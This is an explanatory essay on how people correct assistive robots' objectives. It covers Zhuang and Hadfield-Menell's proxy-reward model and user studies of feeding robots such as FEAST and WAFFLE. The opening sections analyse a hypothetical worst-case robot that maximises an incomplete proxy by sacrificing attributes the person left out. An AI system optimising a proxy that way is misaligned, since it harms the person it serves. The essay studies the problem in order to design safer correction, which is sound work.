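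Proposition 3 shows that this isn't enough against a worst-case robot. Suppose Ana tells her robot to improve speed. In the model, it may raise speed by ε per unit of time while lowering quiet by 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, she gains 0.01 points of speed and loses 100 points of quiet in one unit of time. However short the interval is, a small enough ε makes her worse off before she can react. The most she can guarantee is therefore a gain of zero, by switching the robot off at once.

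Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume an *efficient* robot, which never moves to a state if it could get at least as high a proxy score by changing at least one attribute less and none more. It may still sacrifice quiet, but only to gain something the proxy includes.

Under Theorem 3, the person should mention the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. As in Proposition 2, the proxy is her utility function with the other attributes fixed at their current values.

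If the J highest sensitivities are strictly above the rest, then close enough to the present state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises the person's utility. Such a move shifts resources from attributes where they do her less good to attributes where they do her more. In Ana's kitchen at (1, 1, 7, 7), speed and thoroughness have the highest sensitivities, so she should mention those two. A move that raises the proxy is sure to help her only near the present state, because the sensitivities change as the robot works. Once the robot has passed (5, 5, 5, 5), raising the same proxy further makes her worse off.

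Proposition 4 combines these steps. If the robot changes the state at a rate of at most ε, it moves at most εδ in the time δ between updates. The person's utility rises in every round as long as that distance keeps the robot inside the region where Theorem 3 applies. For example, a robot that can shift half a point a minute moves at most one point if Ana checks every two minutes. If the robot gets faster, she has to check more often to keep it within the same distance.

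The guarantee can stop holding before Ana reaches her best state. At (3, 3, 3, 8.54), her utility is 17.5, and the robot should clearly spend less effort on placement. But speed, thoroughness and quiet now tie for the highest sensitivity, and her proxy can include only two of them. If she picks speed and thoroughness, the robot may take the effort from quiet instead of placement, which leaves her slightly worse off.

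Proposition 5 avoids this by combining updates with the rule that the robot leaves unmentioned attributes alone. In each round, the person mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades only between those two. Without updates, the rule left the robot stuck at (1, 1, 7, 7). With updates, Ana first mentions speed and quiet. The robot moves both to 5, which uses the same resources (1 + 49 = 25 + 25) and raises her utility from 16 to 18. She then mentions thoroughness and placement, and her utility rises to 20, the highest possible. In general, her utility keeps rising while any two sensitivities differ. Once they are all equal and the robot has used all its resources, no feasible state is better, because the model assumes diminishing returns (U is concave and C is convex).

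Ana never has to write down a complete objective, but she still has a lot to do. She has to know how much each attribute matters to her right now relative to the resources the robot needs to provide it, including the attributes she leaves out of the proxy. She has to get the trade-offs within the proxy right and check before the robot has gone too far. The robot must also not interfere when she changes its proxy. In the model, her corrections take no effort, she makes no mistakes, and only her preferences count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality and the combining of several people's preferences to future work.

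### Do people notice when a robot follows their preferences?

Meals with a feeding robot come fairly close to meeting the model's conditions. The person is present for every bite, the arm moves slowly, and many mistakes, such as a dropped carrot, are easy to fix.

Early systems gave users control by having them start each step. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019), the user clicked one button to scoop food, another to wipe the spoon and a third to bring it to the mouth. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) objects that triggering every bite manually is hard for people with cognitive disabilities and inconvenient when eating with others.

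People do not always prefer a robot that does more of the work. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues found that participants with mobility impairments did not prefer a partly autonomous feeding robot to one with low autonomy. The participants tended to favour voice control when eating alone and a web interface when eating with others.

A person can correct a robot only if they can tell that it isn't doing what they want. Canal, Torras and Alenyà tested this in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) with 30 able-bodied adults aged 20 to 39. Robot arms fed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move, how often it should speak, and one setting specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. The robot then did the task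 twice. For two of the tasks, one run followed the participant's choices and the other deliberately went against them, while for the third task neither run followed them.

Participants had to decide whether the robot had followed their preferences in the first run or the second, or say that they were unsure. They were right in 65 of 90 cases, or 72 per cent, compared with about a third if they had guessed. They did best with the shoe (80 per cent) and worst with feeding (67 per cent), perhaps because the researchers had kept the range of feeding speeds narrow for safety. They were wrong most often when neither run had followed their preferences, and some people picked a run anyway, though they were visibly in doubt.

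The evidence that people valued this is weaker. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 when one run had used them and 3.27 when neither had. The difference was significant for the shoe, the jacket and all tasks together, but Canal and colleagues report no significant result for feeding alone. The question was also leading, and participants did not rate the two runs separately. Later feeding studies used real food and included people who need help to eat.

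### Real meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues expected things to go wrong during a meal and gave users ways to respond. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image, and the arm picks it up and brings it to their mouth. At any time, the user can pause the arm, choose what it does next or steer it directly. Users of an earlier system by Bhattacharjee and colleagues could stop the arm but could not restart it or customise its movements.

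Five people with motor impairments and one community researcher, Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia and helped to design the system, each ate a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room:

| Participant | Attempts that picked up the food | Median time per bite | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 79% | 2 min 26 s | D |
| P2 | 65% | 1 min 10 s | C |
| P3 | 69% | 1 min 0 s | F |
| P4 | 88% | 1 min 10 s | A+ |
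| P5 | 79% | 1 min 15 s | B+ |
| Ko | 78% | 1 min 41 s | A |

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. Nanavati and colleagues cite earlier work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for the view that picking up food on 80 per cent of attempts is good enough for practical use. But P1 and P5 had the same success rate and gave very different grades, possibly because P1 used a slower version of the robot. P3, who already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot does, had the quickest bites and gave an F. On average, participants rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, which neither speed nor success rate measures.

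Ko then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself all ten meals. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others, so he checked and adjusted the arm's positions before each meal. "You eat in different environments," he said in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). When reflections from his forehead confused the face detector, he had a caregiver put a cap on him.

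In some lighting, the detector was so unreliable that he didn't want the arm to approach his face by itself. Steering it by hand took many small movements, so he changed its resting position until he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button press. The designers had not anticipated this. The robot managed at least 80 per cent of transfers to the mouth by itself in only six of the ten meals, and at least 80 per cent of pick-ups in only five. Without these controls, he would probably have needed a caregiver for several of the meals.

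He didn't want control over everything, and when the researchers discussed letting him customise the robot's model of nearby obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that". One of his goals had been to eat while working, but he had to watch the robot too closely to do so. By the end of the week, he had decided that meals deserved his attention. A robot that had recorded only his original goal would have kept optimising for less distracting meals.

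### Turning a request into a change of plan

Ko made his changes through a settings menu, whereas *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another had a tracheostomy and needed to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose bites by itself when they ate with others, but another said that pressing a switch and waiting "makes me then feel like I'm no longer in control".

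FEAST stores each skill, such as picking up a bite, as a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan of steps and conditions with adjustable settings. For a bite, these include a speed (low, medium or high), a waiting time between 5 and 100 seconds, and whether to ask for confirmation. The system handles a request as follows:

1. The user speaks or types a request, such as "always move as fast as possible".
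2. A language model, GPT-4o, translates it into specific changes. This request would change the speed in several trees.
3. A program checks that the steps and settings exist. If they don't, it sends the error back to the language model, which can try again up to three times.
4. A further check allows only values within the set ranges and only three kinds of new step: pausing, waiting for a gesture, and retracting the arm from positions the researchers have tested.
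5. If the changes pass, the system makes them. Otherwise it rejects them.
6. The language model tells the user in plain words what has changed or why the request failed.

A request to wait two minutes would fail in step 4, because 120 seconds is out of range. The summary in step 6 lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the next bite. Users can also ask why the robot did something or what it would do in another situation, and they can teach it new gestures. One community researcher created a long open-mouth gesture because an ordinary one would have triggered the robot whenever he talked.

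Jenamani and colleagues report that, by their own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for the system Ko used. Two community researchers each ate three meals with FEAST at home, one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. They reported a low mental workload and more control than with a human caregiver, and one found it easier to tell the robot what they wanted. Both had been working with the team since 2022 and are co-authors, so a newcomer might find FEAST harder to use.

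FEAST changes the plan directly instead of inferring a reward function. This makes a correction quick and easy to check, but the request has to match a setting or step that the designers made available. If Ingrid asked a robot like this to be less bossy, it could perhaps speak less or wait longer, but it would have no setting for tone.

### What a count of bites leaves out

A feeding robot could pick up every bite and still make dinner with friends miserable. *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, an earlier study by Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues, argued that feeding is a service within a community, not just an exchange between a robot and an eater. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating out with a robot. They described scenes such as a family dinner or a business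 meal, and an image generator turned their descriptions into storyboards.

Much of the help the participants wanted went beyond getting food to the mouth. They imagined the robot lifting a glass for a toast, passing dishes, turning over a menu, taking a bank card out of a wallet and helping them leave the restaurant safely. They expected it to help with these things when told to, but not to start a toast itself. They also wanted it to stay in the background. One wanted it to "just beep", and another wanted a light that showed what it was about to do. They disagreed about whether it should have a personality or talk to their friends.

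A success rate wouldn't measure most of this, and a correction system designed for people eating alone might not account for it either. Someone deep in conversation can't easily stop to type a request. One participant would press buttons when feeling well but might need more help when tired or sore, so the way she gives corrections has to change along with her preferences. Six people in the United States imagined these scenes, and no robot took part, so the scenes suggest what to test but don't show what people would like in practice.

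### Showing reasons that a person can dispute

FEAST can explain what it did, but an explanation is more useful if the person can reply to it. Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes that robots decide by weighing arguments from everyone involved. In *gradual argumentation*, each argument has a base score, supporting and attacking arguments adjust it, and the robot acts on the resulting strength.

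Researchers use several rules to calculate that strength. One common rule combines several supporters or attackers with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on into

$$1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots$$

If S is the combined support and A the combined attack, an argument with base score b then has the final strength

$$\begin{cases} b + (1-b)(S-A) & S \ge A\\ b - b\,(A-S) & S < A\end{cases}$$

Suppose Ingrid's robot is deciding whether to let her dress herself. It starts from a score of 0.5 and lets her if the final score is above that. Her wish for independence supports letting her, with a strength of 0.8. A carer objects that Ingrid's shoulder hurts (0.6) and that breakfast starts in ten minutes (0.6). The two objections have a combined strength of 0.84, slightly more than her wish, so the score falls to 0.48 and the robot starts to dress her.

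If the robot gives these reasons, Ingrid can answer that she doesn't mind being late. Her reply attacks the breakfast argument with a score of 0.9 and reduces its strength to 0.06. The combined strength of the objections falls to 0.62, the proposal's strength rises to 0.59, and the robot hands her the blouse. She has corrected the decision by answering one argument, without understanding the rest of the calculation. With a single learned score, she could only have said that the decision was wrong.

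The robot still needs a base score for each argument. Civit and colleagues have developed functions that turn a person's ranking of arguments into base scores, but many sets of scores fit one ranking. If independence had scored 0.9 instead of 0.8, the robot would have let Ingrid dress herself without her having to say anything. Somebody also has to decide how much weight the carer's arguments get relative to hers.

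Civit's framework can add or change arguments without retraining. So far, it has a theoretical validation and one use case, in which a robot assesses frailty in older adults. Explanations, a method for updating scores after a user objects, and further user studies are still planned. It is an open question whether people like Ingrid would want to argue with a robot.

### What correction costs

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, Ana can correct the robot as often as she likes without effort. In practice, corrections take effort, and she should stop when the next one would take more effort than it is worth. At (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), her utility is already 19.66 out of 20, so another correction can add at most 0.34. If the effort of making it would lower her utility by half a point, she is better off leaving the robot as it is.

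The effort involves other people as well as the user. Researchers set up the robot, cut Ko's food and monitored the software at every meal. Ko expected that if setup took too long, his caregivers would offer to feed him themselves, and he thought that would be reasonable. Exoskeleton wearers could tune a device in about eleven minutes, but a feeding robot may need adjusting again whenever the plate, the chair or the light changes. Robots that ask about neglected features can direct a person's effort where it helps most, though each question takes time.

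Robots can also infer some corrections from behaviour. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) used a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a throat microphone to predict how many seconds remained until the wearer's next bite. The arm moves forward when the prediction is at or below a threshold that the user sets, and otherwise stops. If the prediction is 5.5 seconds, the arm advances at a threshold of 6 and waits at 5. The user only has to choose how assertive the robot should be, and it then adjusts its timing to their chewing and talking. In a study with 15 people without motor impairments, most preferred this to opening their mouths as a signal or being fed at fixed intervals, both alone and in company. Two people with motor impairments also used it successfully at home. Researchers at the University of Southampton are combining explicit feedback with signs of frustration in the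 face, body and voice, although a laugh or a frown can be hard to interpret.

Correcting the objective also takes skill. Ko had learned technical concepts in regular meetings with the researchers, and he invented solutions that a new user might never think of. Nanavati and colleagues left customisation and direct steering out of the introduction they gave to the other five participants, because people tend to concentrate on a device's main functions at first. The best evidence for user control therefore comes from unusually experienced users. An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST found it better than a version without personalisation, but she did not depend on it to eat.

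Mistaken or inconsistent feedback can mean that a correction leaves the person worse off. If Ana's robot has reached (5.5, 5.5, 4.44, 4.44) and she still asks for more speed and thoroughness, an efficient robot will make her worse off by doing what she asked. In more than a quarter of cases, participants in Canal and colleagues' study were wrong or unsure about whether the robot had followed their preferences, so people may also correct a robot that was already doing what they wanted. And if Ingrid asks for fast bites at lunch and slow ones at dinner, a single speed setting keeps only her latest request. She may have been inconsistent, or just more tired in the evening. Asking her which it was would add to the effort of correcting the robot.

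Disagreement with family and carers is harder to handle. One of Ko's caregivers thought the robot was too limited for the food he likes. A participant in Kashyap and colleagues' study suggested that an aide could correct the robot because the aide might "better interpret what the person meant". This would help someone whose speech the robot often misunderstands, but it would also let an aide in a hurry speed up the meal, and the robot might record the faster pace as the eater's own preference.

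It would help to record who made each correction and let different people decide different things. A clinician could set the fastest safe pace for someone with a tracheostomy, while the person chooses any pace below it and decides when the next bite comes. FEAST's fixed ranges already work somewhat like this, except that its designers set them. Dividing decisions this way doesn't settle cases where safety and preference can't be separated, as when Ingrid wants to dress herself on a morning when her daughter is sure she will fall.
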